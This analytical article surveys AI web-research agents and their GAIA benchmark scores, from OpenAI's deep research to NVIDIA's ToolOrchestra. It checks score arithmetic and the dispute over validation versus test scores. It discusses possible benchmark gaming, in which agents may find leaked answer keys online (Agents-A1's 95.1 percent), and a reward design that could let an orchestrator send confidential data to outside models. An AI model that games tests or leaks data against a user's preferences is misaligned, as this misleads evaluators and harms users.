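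Magentic-One got its persistence from hand-written rules, such as the stall counter that forced a new plan. OpenAI reports that its model learned to plan, backtrack and react to new information through training. The model still needs a scaffold to operate the browser and return the results, but the scaffold doesn't have to decide when a search has failed.

OpenAI published a partial record of the model working on a Level 1 question. The task is to name the nano-compound studied in the article from the 2012 *Scientific Reports* conference proceedings that does not mention plasmons or plasmonics. The model soon finds one of the proceedings, on plasmonic crystals, but has trouble with a web page, possibly because the site blocks automated visitors. It looks for a cached copy and searches for specific phrases. Later it identifies four conference articles, connects them to the 2012 spring meeting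 of the European Materials Research Society, and starts looking for lists of the meeting's papers, including on the news page of one author's laboratory.

OpenAI hides the rest of the record to protect the answer. By that point the model has made nine searches and visited ten pages, on a question from the level that is supposed to take a person about five steps. A developer could give a scripted agent a rule for pages that don't load, but seems less likely to write one for tracing an article through the meeting where its authors presented it.

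The record is one example that OpenAI chose, but the company's other tests also suggest that longer browsing helps. On a separate set of expert-level tasks, the model did better as OpenAI allowed more tool calls, up to about 80.

OpenAI did not publish a GAIA score for o3 with deep research's tools but without its browsing training. Deep research also had a stronger base model than the agents of 2024, and probably a better browser, so it is unknown how much the training contributed.

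### One attempt and 64 attempts

OpenAI's launch post gives these scores, in percent:

| | Previous best | Deep research, pass@1 | Deep research, cons@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 67.92 | 74.29 | 78.66 |
| Level 2 | 67.44 | 69.06 | 73.21 |
| Level 3 | 42.31 | 47.6 | 58.03 |
| All questions | 63.64 | 67.36 | 72.57 |

The cons@64 scores are based only on the most common answer to each question across 64 attempts. The pass@1 scores must be averages over several attempts, presumably the same 64, because 74.29 percent of 53 questions is not a whole number.

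Voting adds 5.2 points, or between eight and nine questions. It would add nothing if the model always gave the same answer to the same question, so the model must often have reached the right answer in most of its attempts at a question and missed it in the others.

The published gap understates how much the answers varied because it is the gains from voting minus the losses. If the model gets a question right in 60 percent of its attempts, voting raises its score on that question from 0.6 to 1. If it is right in only 20 percent and one wrong answer is more common, voting lowers the score from 0.2 to 0.

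The two scores set an upper limit on the model's reliability. Voting got 72.57 percent of the questions right. Even if all the correct single attempts were on those questions, the model answered them correctly only 67.36 / 72.57 = 93 percent of the time. So at least 7 percent of its attempts at those questions failed, although it could usually answer them. The same calculation gives at least 6 percent at Levels 1 and 2 and at least 18 percent at Level 3. Longer questions offer more chances to go wrong, but Level 3 has only 26 questions, so the ten-point gain from voting at that level amounts to fewer than three questions.

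The single-attempt score of 67.36 is more useful for judging the product, because someone who asks for one report gets one attempt. Voting is also hard to apply to long reports, since no two attempts will match. OpenAI lists poor confidence calibration among the system's weaknesses, as it often fails to convey how uncertain it is. A user who gets a bad attempt may therefore have no warning. Princeton University now measures consistency across repeated runs on GAIA as well as accuracy.

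The 64 attempts also drew a complaint about cost from Trase, a competitor. Red Cell Partners estimated OpenAI's cost at $1,100 to $1,300 per question, against about $10 for Trase. The estimate multiplies $17 to $20 per attempt by 64, and the source of that per-attempt price is unclear. It also compares OpenAI's vote across 64 attempts with a system that mostly answered in a single pass. With one attempt each, Trase costs about half as much at those prices and scores 70.3 percent on the validation set, against OpenAI's 67.36.

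### Hugging Face's copy

Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to reproduce the system. The result, Open Deep Research, scored 55.15 percent on the validation set, or 91 of 165 questions, according to Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025). The scaffold was open, but Hugging Face ran it with o1, a closed OpenAI model. The team did no training. It took a simple text-based browser and a file reader from Magentic-One, modified them slightly, and connected them to its own agent library, smolagents.

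*JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese retailer JD.com, lists Open Deep Research's scores as 67.9 percent at Level 1, 53.5 percent at Level 2 and 34.6 percent at Level 3. Open Deep Research therefore answered about 20 fewer questions correctly than OpenAI's single-attempt average, and about 13 of those were at Level 2.

Hugging Face suspected that OpenAI's better browser explained part of the difference. One of Hugging Face's example questions asks which fruits in the 2008 painting *Embroidery from Uzbekistan* were on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner that later served as a floating prop for the film *The Last Voyage*. The answer must list the fruits clockwise from the 12 o'clock position. A text-only browser can help find the ship and the menu, but it can't show how the fruit is arranged in the painting.

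Open Deep Research calls tools by writing short Python programs, while many agents request them in JSON, a text format for structured data, with one tool call per request. A program can call several tools, repeat a step for every item on a list, and save a result for later use.

An illustration in The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* shows two agents comparing the price of a smartphone in several countries. The JSON agent needs separate actions to get the exchange rate, look up the price and calculate the taxes, while the code agent handles everything in one loop. In another example, from Hugging Face, four parallel sequences of five actions require 20 JSON requests but only one program. Hugging Face also cites a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which code reduced the number of steps by about 30 percent. The savings should be smaller when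 the model has to read one page before it can choose the next, as it often does on GAIA.

When Hugging Face had the same setup write its actions in JSON instead of code, the validation score fell from 55 to 33 percent. That drop of about 36 questions is far too large to be due to chance. The company credits code for most of its improvement over Magentic-One, which had scored 46 percent.

But the JSON version scored 13 points below Magentic-One, whose tools it had borrowed and whose models were no newer than o1. If the format were the only problem, it should have come much closer. The team had built its agent around code, so perhaps the JSON version got less attention. Code probably does help, since models see a lot of it in training, but the format alone likely doesn't account for all 22 points.

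The public demo showed some of the roughness of a one-day project. One visitor's question failed because the agent kept adding material to its input without a limit, then tried to send 709,582 tokens (pieces of words) to a model that accepted at most 128,000. The scaffold was still useful to other researchers. Princeton HAL's *HF Open Deep Research* lists 15 models that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has since run in the scaffold.

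### Manus

Manus takes a request such as planning a trip, breaks it into steps, and uses web browsing and other tools to produce a finished result. *From Mind to Machine* (2025), a review of the system, describes it as able to do this without step-by-step prompts.

Its developers had to choose between training an agent from open models and building on the in-context learning of the strongest existing models, as Ji (2025) recalls in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from the instructions and examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Ji had spent years on language software that needed weeks of retraining for each new version, and considered that too slow for a young product.

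The team built on existing models so that Manus would benefit whenever those models improved, much as H2O.ai had hoped with its simple agent in 2024. *Manus Context Engineering*, a summary of Ji's account, reports that this let the team release improvements in hours, and that they rebuilt the scaffold four times.

Most of the engineering went into managing the model's input at each step. A typical Manus task takes around 50 tool calls. Before each one, the model has to process the task's history, including web pages and error messages, to write a short request. Its input is about 100 times as long as its output. The scaffold can save much of this work with a KV-cache, which stores the model's calculations on text it has already processed. The cache only helps if the beginning of the input stays exactly the same from one step to the next, so even a timestamp at the top of the instructions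 can prevent it from being reused.

On its home page, Manus reported single-attempt scores of 86.5 percent at Level 1, 70.1 percent at Level 2 and 57.7 percent at Level 3. The company used the same configuration as its public product and took its comparison figures for OpenAI from the deep research launch post.

Manus gave no overall score, and some trackers list the wrong number as one. Steel's GAIA tracker, last updated in April 2026, lists Manus at 86.5 percent overall, just below a group of systems with official test scores. That figure is the Level 1 score, as eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI’s?* also reports. It could not be the average, because Manus scored lower at both of the other levels.

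Weighting the three scores by the number of validation questions gives (53 × 86.5 + 86 × 70.1 + 26 × 57.7) / 165 = 73.4 percent. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a paper about a business agent named Leni, gives the same figure. The correction does not change Manus's place on Steel's list, but it reduces Manus's lead over OpenAI's cons@64 score from 14 points to less than one.

Manus scored six points above OpenAI's pass@1 result, a lead of about ten questions. Six or seven of those were at Level 1, and the two systems almost tied at Level 2. Six points is not a decisive lead on a test this small. Leni scored 75.2 percent, nearly eight points above OpenAI, and the paper still found that the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

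The result shows that a scaffold around existing models could perform at least as well as a model trained for browsing. It can't show which approach is better, because the two systems used different underlying models.

### The dispute over validation scores

H2O.ai objected to both launches. It had first topped the test leaderboard in December 2024 and had just regained the lead with 75 percent. In *H2O.ai Tops the General AI Assistant Test*, the company compared the validation set to an open-book exam and pointed out that OpenAI and Manus had used it, while H2O.ai reported test scores. Trase made a similar complaint about OpenAI. Some versions of the complaint also include the accusation that OpenAI compared its own validation scores with other companies' test scores.

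The "previous best" scores in OpenAI's table show that this stronger accusation is wrong. A score on one level must be a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of questions at that level. GAIA's three levels have 53, 86 and 26 validation questions, which leaves 93, 159 and 49 for the test set.

| | Score in OpenAI's table | Match on the validation set | Nearest possible score on the test set |
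|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 67.92 | 36/53 = 67.92 | 63/93 = 67.74 |
| Level 2 | 67.44 | 58/86 = 67.44 | 107/159 = 67.30 |
| Level 3 | 42.31 | 11/26 = 42.31 | 21/49 = 42.86 |

To two decimals, all three scores are possible on the validation set and none is possible on the test set. They correspond to 105 correct answers in total, which gives H2O.ai's validation score of 63.64 percent. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists the same four numbers as the result of H2O.ai's agent with Claude 3.5. Wizwand's *AI Agent Reasoning and Tool-use on GAIA* lists different scores for H2O.ai on the test set, 78.49, 64.78 and 40.82 percent, with an average of 65.12 percent. These match 73/93, 103/159, 20/49 and 196/301.

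The overall averages show that OpenAI's scores come from the validation set, although the scores are averaged over many attempts and so don't correspond to whole numbers of questions. Weighting the pass@1 scores for the three levels by the number of validation questions at each level gives the published average of 67.36, while the test counts would give 67.18. For cons@64, the validation counts give the published 72.57 and the test counts would give 72.42. Hugging Face also described OpenAI's result as a validation score at the time, and added that nobody knew how deep research would do on the private test questions.

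Manus's Level 3 score is 15/26, but its Level 1 and Level 2 scores, 86.5 and 70.1 percent, don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 53 and 86. They do match 45/52 and 61/87, which would keep the total across all three levels at 165 questions. The team may have counted one Level 1 question as Level 2, or the scores may be averages over several runs.

The scores OpenAI compared were all from the validation set, and Manus copied the comparison. If anything, the comparison with pass@1 favored H2O.ai, since McKinney reported that H2O.ai's agent voted over three attempts.

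OpenAI can fairly be criticized for never saying which questions it had used. It wrote that its model was "topping the external leaderboard" and linked to Hugging Face's site, which had separate rankings for the two sets of questions. Most readers would take that to mean the ranking for the set with secret answers. OpenAI had apparently not submitted to either ranking, because Hugging Face promoted its own 55 percent as the best single-attempt result anyone had submitted.

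In the post criticizing its rivals, H2O.ai made the comparison it warned about. It set its 75 percent on the test set beside their validation scores and announced that it was ahead of OpenAI and level with Manus. Wizwand's table also compares H2O.ai's test score with OpenAI's validation score. This makes OpenAI's lead look smaller, at 2.2 points instead of 3.7, because H2O.ai did slightly better on the test set than on the validation set.

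Other systems usually scored lower on the test set than on the validation set. JD.com's agent, released later in 2025, dropped from 75.2 percent to 67.1. With a similar drop, deep research would have scored about 59 percent on the test set and Manus about 65. With a small gain like H2O.ai's, they would have scored about 69 and 75. OpenAI's claim to a new record therefore holds for the validation set, but on the test set deep research might have scored above or below H2O.ai's 65.12 percent.

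*Agent KB* (2025), a study of agents that reuse past experience, used the validation set partly because most earlier work had reported validation scores, which made comparison easier. The researchers also needed the correct answers to give their agent feedback between attempts. That made sense for their experiment, but outsiders distrust validation scores because any developer can check the answers and try again.

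*Why Some AI Agents Are Gaming the GAIA Benchmark* summarizes a post by the Chinese blogger Baobao Algorithm Notes and treats 67.92, 67.44 and 42.31 as suspiciously high scores from OpenAI and Manus. They are H2O.ai's scores, which both companies had labeled as the previous best. The scores' match with the validation set shows which questions were used, but it isn't evidence that anyone copied the answers. OpenAI said in a footnote to its launch post that the answers had leaked widely online and that it had blocked several websites to keep its model from finding them.

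That footnote is the closest OpenAI came to a reply, and it predates the complaints. On the leaderboard's discussion page, a user named spongebobb asked why Manus was missing, in a post titled *Manus got a high socre on GAIA but not in the leaderboard?* Another user suggested that the company had reported only validation results and never submitted to the leaderboard. Neither Manus nor OpenAI seems to have answered the criticism in public, and in April 2026 Steel's tracker still relied on the companies' own announcements for both systems.

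## Open models trained to search the web

OpenAI trained a model to browse for deep research but kept it closed, and Hugging Face's open imitation still ran on OpenAI's o1. In late 2025, several teams released models trained for this kind of work that anyone could download. *MiroThinker* (2025) describes one family, which the MiroMind team released in November 2025 in three sizes, with 8, 30 and 72 billion parameters. The largest scored 81.9 percent on a text-only selection of GAIA questions, compared with 76.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting.

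MiroMind used three stages of training to teach Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, general-purpose open models from Alibaba, to search the web. The models first learned to imitate recorded searches, then trained on comparisons of good and bad searches, and finally practiced on the live web. All three stages require many questions with known answers.

### Questions written by software

A GAIA question took about two hours of human work, which is too slow for training. MiroMind automated the job:

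1. The software picks a page from Wikipedia or another heavily linked source. It follows a random link, then a link from the next page, and so on, until it has a small group of connected pages.
2. It extracts facts from these pages that relate to the subject of the first one.
3. It makes the facts vaguer. Paris becomes "a European capital", and March 15, 2023 becomes a spring in the 2020s.
4. A language model combines several of the vague facts into one question.

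*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), about a rival model from Alibaba, includes a question made in a similar way. It describes a military officer who governed a territory in western North America and whose report on a mineral discovery led to a commemorative coin. In the year of the coin, the officer's mounted unit fought a neighboring country. The task is to name the regiment with which the unit, by then renamed, swapped places in the 1930s.

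The officer must be Richard Mason, who governed California at the start of the gold rush and commanded the First Dragoons. The First Dragoons became the 1st Cavalry Regiment in 1861, and the answer is the 12th Cavalry Regiment. The question gives no names to search for, so an agent has to identify the officer before it can look up the unit.

Software can also write bad questions. The answer to another Tongyi sample, a chemistry question, names an orbital of a silicon–carbon bond, although neither molecule in the question has such a bond. Alibaba checks the answers automatically, but some errors evidently get through. About a third of GAIA's human-written drafts had flaws too. Errors matter less in training than in a benchmark, because no single training question has much effect.

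### Imitating recorded searches

MiroMind had larger open models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, answer the questions with tools, and kept records of their work. Each record alternates between the model's reasoning, its tool requests and the results. In the first training stage, the training software gives MiroThinker a record up to some point and adjusts MiroThinker's weights to make the recorded next thought and tool request more likely. No tools run at this stage, since the results are already in the record. Even strong models produced messy records, with repeated passages and requests for tools that didn't exist, so the team repaired or discarded those records.

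The second stage uses pairs of records for the same question, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. Training makes the correct record more likely relative to the wrong one. MiroMind ranked the records mainly by whether their answers were correct. It set no rules about the number of steps or the length of the plan, because it found that such rules introduced biases and didn't carry over well to other tasks.

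MiroThinker outscored at least one of its teachers, DeepSeek-V3.1. *MiroThinker* reports GAIA scores of 73.5 percent for the 30-billion-parameter student and 81.9 percent for the largest, against 63.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. The DeepSeek score comes from other developers' reports and may reflect weaker tools. Still, a student can plausibly overtake its teacher, because the later training stages reward correct answers rather than resemblance to the teacher.

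### Reinforcement learning on the final answer

The third stage is reinforcement learning, as in OpenAI's deep research, but MiroMind published its method. The model makes several attempts at the same question with working search and code tools. Each attempt earns a reward for a correct answer, minus a penalty if it ignores the required format. The software then compares each attempt's reward R with the average for the group of G attempts:

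advantage of attempt i = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the choices in the others less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and two of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct attempt gets only +0.125. A correct attempt therefore changes the model more on a hard question than on an easy one.

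If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Alibaba therefore trains Tongyi DeepResearch only on questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and replaces them as the model improves. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* attributes the success of this stage more to good data and reliable tools than to the exact algorithm.

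Reinforcement learning raised the 30-billion-parameter MiroThinker's scores by 8 to 10 points on average across several benchmarks, including GAIA. It also made the model's searches much longer. MiroMind concludes that more tool calls improve performance in the same way that a larger model does. I expect some of that effect to be real, since longer searches can catch errors.

But training changed the quality of the searches as well as their length, so the results can't show that the extra calls caused the improvement. MiroMind also found that some of the extra calls were redundant.

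### Keeping track of a long search

MiroThinker can make up to 600 tool calls on one question, but it can take in only about 256,000 tokens at a time. That leaves roughly 430 tokens per call, much less than a typical web page. The scaffold therefore keeps all the model's thoughts and tool requests but only the five most recent results. A small separate model also reduces each web page to the information the agent requested.

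For example, an agent might find a clinical trial's enrollment on its 12th tool call and need it on its 40th, when the page is no longer in its input. The agent can still use the number if it wrote it down in its reasoning. Otherwise, it must open the page again.

Tongyi DeepResearch has a mode in which the model rewrites a running report after every step. Its next input contains only the question, the report, and the latest tool call and result. The input hardly grows, but the model loses any fact it leaves out of the report.

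Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the five-result rule on several open models in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026). On GAIA, the rule raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 4.8 points, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 4.8, and left DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max's unchanged. A change of 4.8 points is only five questions, but the pattern was similar in a test on a fixed collection of documents, where models of middling strength gained up to 11.7 points and the strongest mostly gained little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models can already ignore old text and sometimes need what the rule removes.

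### The 103 text-only questions

MiroThinker scored 81.9 percent on a subset of 103 of the 165 validation questions. The other 62 include those that depend on images, audio or video, which a text-only model cannot process, such as the question about the fruit in a painting.

The subset also has a smaller share of hard questions, with about 12 percent at Level 3 compared with 16 percent in the full validation set. This share comes from the scores that *JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists for Search-o1, an earlier open agent, which are 53.8, 34.6 and 16.7 percent on the three levels and 39.8 percent overall. They match 21 of 39, 18 of 52 and 2 of 12 questions, or 41 of 103 in total. The difference has only a small effect on scores. With the subset's mix of levels, OpenAI's deep research would rise from 67.4 to about 68.5 percent.

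The missing questions matter far more. MiroThinker answered about 84 of the 103 text-only questions correctly, so its score on the full validation set could be anywhere from 51 percent, if it failed the other 62 questions, to 89 percent, if it got them all right.

Published tables mix text-only scores with scores from the full validation set. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* places Search-o1's text-only score beside full validation scores, and MiroMind lists OpenAI's 67.4 percent, from all 165 questions, in the same column as its own text-only results. Wizwand's list *General AI Assistant on GAIA text-only* includes Tongyi DeepResearch at 70.9 percent, but Alibaba reports using the full validation set, which it counts as 166 questions. If that score is from the full set, Tongyi DeepResearch was tested on harder questions than the models around it on the list.

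Wizwand's March 2026 list ranks MiroThinker first, followed at some distance by GPT-5 High at 76.4 percent, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 75.1 and WebSailor-V2-30B, another Alibaba search model, at 74.1. The comparison with DeepSeek is doubtful because MiroMind's table gives DeepSeek-V3.2 only 63.5 percent. The two scores may come from different releases or different scaffolds.

MiroMind also tracked accuracy on these 103 questions during reinforcement learning. This could have influenced which settings or model version the team chose, though it is different from training on the questions.

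### Language models as graders

Several teams scored GAIA answers with a language model instead of the official scoring program. MiroMind used GPT-4.1, Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B, and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini.

A model used as a grader can accept a correct answer that the official program would reject over its wording. This is fairer to the agent, but it probably raises scores compared with the leaderboard. The grader can also accept wrong answers, for example a long one that mentions the right name among several others. Measuring the effect would require grading the same answers both ways.

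| Model | Date | Parameters | Score (%) | Questions | Attempts | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Oct 2025 | 30.5B, 3.3B active per token | 70.9 | Full validation set, according to Alibaba | Average of 3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
| MiroThinker v1.0 | Nov 2025 | 8B | 66.4 | 103 text-only | Average of 8 | GPT-4.1 |
| MiroThinker v1.0 | Nov 2025 | 30B | 73.5 | 103 text-only | Average of 8 | GPT-4.1 |
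| MiroThinker v1.0 | Nov 2025 | 72B | 81.9 | 103 text-only | Average of 8 | GPT-4.1 |
| WebSailor-V2 | Listed Mar 2026 | 30B | 74.1 | Text-only, according to Wizwand | Not listed | Not listed |
| Agents-A1 | June 2026 | 35B, about 3B active per token | 96.0 | Probably text-only | pass@1 | Unclear |
| Agents-A1-4B | July 2026 | 4B | 95.1 | Probably text-only | Probably pass@1 | Unclear |

### The 95.1 percent claim for a 4-billion-parameter model

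The best 4-billion-parameter model on Wizwand's March list scored 70.4 percent. In July 2026, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released one that reportedly scored 95.1 percent. The claim comes from the model's download page, InternScience's *Agents-A1-4B*, which lists 58.3 percent for Qwen3.5-4B, a general model of the same size.

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes the training of the larger Agents-A1, which came out in June. The team first trained it to imitate about 100,000 records of long tasks. They then trained specialist models for search, science and other fields, and had the main model attempt tasks itself while the relevant specialist guided its choice of words. The imitation stage raised the GAIA score from 59.8 to 95.2 percent, and the later stages added less than a point.

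Neither source specifies which GAIA questions the team used, but judging by the scores, it was probably a set of 103. InternScience's *Agents-A1* lists five other models at 98.06, 87.38, 82.52, 80.58 and 78.64 percent. These equal 101, 90, 85, 83 and 81 correct answers out of 103, and none of them is possible with 165 questions. The small model's 95.1 percent fits 98 out of 103. The larger model's 96.04 percent fits neither 103 nor 165 questions, but it equals 97 out of 101, so perhaps that run was missing two questions.

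The larger model had three tools: a search engine that returns 50 results per query, a page reader that summarizes what it finds, and Python. It could take up to 300 turns per question. The paper refers to each benchmark's "official judge model", but GAIA has none, so it is unclear how the team graded the GAIA answers.

Agents-A1's precautions against leaked answers are also unclear. The evaluation section of its paper mentions no blocked websites, and a leaked answer could easily appear among the 50 results returned for each query. MiroMind, by contrast, blocked its search tools from Hugging Face, where copies of the answers might turn up.

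The scores give more reason for caution. Agents-A1-4B beat Qwen3.5-4B by 37 points on GAIA but by only 20 on BrowseComp, a harder browsing test, and by 14 to 17 on two other search benchmarks. It also missed only five of the 103 GAIA questions. Hugging Face considers 27 of the 165 validation questions defective, so about 17 of the 103 would be defective if they were spread evenly. It would be surprising for an agent working honestly from the web to match the answer key on most of those, although a lenient judge could account for some of the matches.

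The paper also gives two different GAIA scores for the search specialist, 85.4 percent in the text and 95.1 percent in the table. None of this proves that the models found leaked answers, but the 95.1 percent score is weak evidence of what a 4-billion-parameter model can do by itself.

When a user asked how further training could make a 35-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.5, InternScience replied that the evaluation setup and scaffold mattered just as much as the training. It has published its evaluation code, so other researchers could rerun the test and block known sources of leaked answers.

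### Whether GAIA still needs a frontier model

An agent no longer needs one of the most capable models of its day to do well on the text-only questions. In November 2025, MiroThinker's largest version scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-5, averaged over eight runs with Hugging Face blocked. That lead is about six questions, which is too few to show that MiroThinker was better, but it was at least roughly level. Even excluding Agents-A1, Wizwand's list includes a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 70.4 percent, slightly above Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet at 68.3.

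MiroThinker's scores rise from 66.4 to 81.9 percent across its three sizes, which suggests that size still helps when the training is similar. Newer versions had not clearly beaten the 81.9 percent by March 2026. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes successors with more training on planning and tool use, and one version that checks its reasoning as it goes. Wizwand lists the small version of MiroThinker-1.7 at 80.3 percent.

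Small search models also gain part of their skill by imitating records that larger models produced. A developer can pay to use the larger model once, during training, and then run the small one cheaply. But most of these results leave out the images, audio and video in the full benchmark, so they don't show that a small open model could handle all of GAIA.

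## Systems that pass 90 percent on the hidden test questions

Small open models earned most of their high GAIA scores on text-only questions with public answers. The official leaderboard uses all of GAIA's question types, including images, audio and video, and Hugging Face keeps the answers secret. H2O.ai led the leaderboard with 75 percent in March 2025 and later reached 79.7 percent. By April 16, 2026, Steel's GAIA tracker listed eight official entries above 90 percent. On June 3, CustomGPT.ai submitted an entry that scored 93.36 percent.

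| Entry | Organization | Score (%) | Correct out of 301 | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai Research Lab | CustomGPT.ai | 93.36 | 281 | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI models |
| OPS-Agentic-Search | Alibaba Cloud | 92.36 | 278 | Qwen, Claude 4.6, GPT-5, DeepSeek 3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| openJiuwen-deepagent | Suzhou AI Lab, Shuqian Tech | 92.36 | 278 | GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude |
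| openJiuwen-deepagent, other version | openJiuwen | 91.69 | 276 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Lemon Agent | Lenovo | 91.36 | 275 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, o3 |
| JoinAI V2.2 | JoinAI-CMCC | 90.70 | 273 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek 3.1, Qwen 3 |
| ToolOrchestra | NVIDIA | 90.37 | 272 | An 8-billion-parameter orchestrator and larger models |
| JoinAI V2.1 | JoinAI-CMCC | 90.03 | 271 | Not listed |
| SU Zero | Shuqian Tech | 90.03 | 271 | Not listed |

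Most of these systems combine models from several companies, but a system can come close to 90 percent with a single model. *Autogenesis* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner and five specialist agents that all run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system can rewrite its own prompts, tools and code as it works. It answered 268 of the test questions correctly, a score of 89.04 percent.

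The same system scored 93.33 percent on the public validation set, so a gap between scores on the public and hidden questions remained in 2026. With self-editing turned off, the system scored 89.70 percent on the validation set and 79.07 percent on the hidden test set.

### CustomGPT.ai's entry

*CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that uses Claude for reasoning, Gemini for images and OpenAI models where they help. CustomGPT.ai did not train a model itself. The scaffold treats every model output as wrong until it has been checked, and it has a backup for every outside service. For example, fetching a web page has seven fallback layers, so one dead link doesn't end the search.

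CustomGPT.ai blocked the system from accessing GAIA's own datasets and required it to use live tools before answering. The company says the work cost about $30,000 over five months, including $7,000 for running the models and $23,000 for engineering. The engineering figure probably covers only part of the engineers' time, since it comes to less than $1,000 a month for each of about six people.

The company reports 91 of 93 correct answers at Level 1, 146 of 159 at Level 2 and 44 of 49 at Level 3, for a total of 281, which matches the overall score. A July 2026 copy of Hugging Face's leaderboard gives 87.76 percent at Level 3 instead of 89.80, which would mean 43 correct answers and an overall score of 93.02 percent. The copy also lists NVIDIA's orchestrator among the entry's models, so it seems to mix cells from different rows. The company's figures are therefore more likely to be right.

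### NVIDIA's trained orchestrator

In Magentic-One, the orchestrator was a general model that followed written instructions. NVIDIA trained a small model specifically for the role. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) started with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and used reinforcement learning to teach it which tool or larger model to call at each step. The trained model runs in the usual agent loop for up to 50 turns per task. Its tools include web search, a search of local documents, Python, specialized math and coding models, and general models such as GPT-5.

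GPT-5 appears in the same list as the search engine, with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. To describe the models, NVIDIA had each one try ten sample tasks and had another model summarize its performance. The summary for Qwen3-32B, for instance, mentions strength in math and biology but mistakes with exact chemical names. During training, NVIDIA varied the available tools and their prices so that the orchestrator would not learn to prefer one model.

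Models that haven't been trained to delegate do it badly. Su and colleagues asked two such models to get the best results at the lowest cost on 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. GPT-5 called itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini in 98 percent of cases, and Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 in 73 percent.

### The reward for accuracy, cost and preference

NVIDIA's reward includes cost, time and the user's choice of tools as well as correct answers. If it included only correct answers, the orchestrator would have no reason to avoid the most expensive model.

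The orchestrator makes several attempts at each training task. For each attempt, the software records the number of calls to each tool, whether the answer was correct, the cost and the time. It then rescales each of these measurements to run from 0 to 1 within the group:

scaled value = (value − lowest in group) / (highest in group − lowest in group)

The software makes cost and time negative, so the cheapest attempt gets 1 for cost and the most expensive gets 0. If all the attempts have the same value for a measure, they all get 0 for it.

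The user's preferences are a list of weights between 0 and 1, one for each tool and one each for accuracy, cost and time. The reward R for a correct attempt is the weighted sum of the scaled values. A wrong attempt gets R = 0, however cheap or fast it was.

Finally, the software compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (R − average R in group) / standard deviation of R in group

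MiroThinker's training used the same comparison without the division.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, cost has a weight of 0.5 and everything else has a weight of 0. Three attempts at one task might work out like this:

| Attempt | Answer | Cost | Scaled accuracy | Scaled cost | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 10 cents | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +1.07 |
| B | Correct | 30 cents | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.27 |
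| C | Wrong | 10 cents | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.34 |

The orchestrator learns most strongly to avoid the wrong answer, and then to prefer the cheap correct one. If attempt C had also been correct, all three attempts would have had the same accuracy, so accuracy would not have affected the reward. A and C would each have received 0.5 and B would have received 0. On tasks that the orchestrator always solves, it therefore learns only to save money or time, or to use the preferred tools.

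The preference part has a weakness. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an employee with confidential data wants to avoid outside services as much as possible. The weights are 1 for local search and two open models that the company can run itself, and 0 for web search, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, accuracy, cost and time.

No weight can be negative, so a call to o3 carries no penalty. An attempt that makes ten local calls and sends one confidential file to o3 would get a higher reward than one that makes five local calls and keeps everything private. The formula also rewards unnecessary local calls, unless the user gives weight to cost or time. NVIDIA's test of how well models follow preferences also counts calls to preferred tools, so NVIDIA's high score on it doesn't rule out the problem.

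### What the small orchestrator contributes

Su and colleagues tested the trained orchestrator on HLE and on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. The costs are averages over these two tests. The numbers of calls to GPT-5 also include a third test, on customer service tasks.

| Model in charge | Can call other models | HLE (%) | FRAMES (%) | Cents per question | Calls to GPT-5 |
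|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1 | 74.0 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 17.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | Yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 27.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | Yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 9.2 | 1.6 |

The two Qwen3-8B rows are the fairest comparison because only the training differs. Training raised the scores by about seven points and cut the cost by two thirds. It seems to have needed little data. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* mentions 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts.

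The lead over GPT-5 with ordinary tools is only about two points on each test, though Su and colleagues call the margin on FRAMES wide. Matching GPT-5 at less than a third of the cost is more impressive.

The orchestrator still depends heavily on the models it calls. When NVIDIA replaced them with models it had not used in training, and left out GPT-5, the HLE score fell from 37.1 to 22.0 percent. The FRAMES score fell only from 76.3 to 73.8 percent, probably because FRAMES questions can be answered from Wikipedia and require less expert knowledge.

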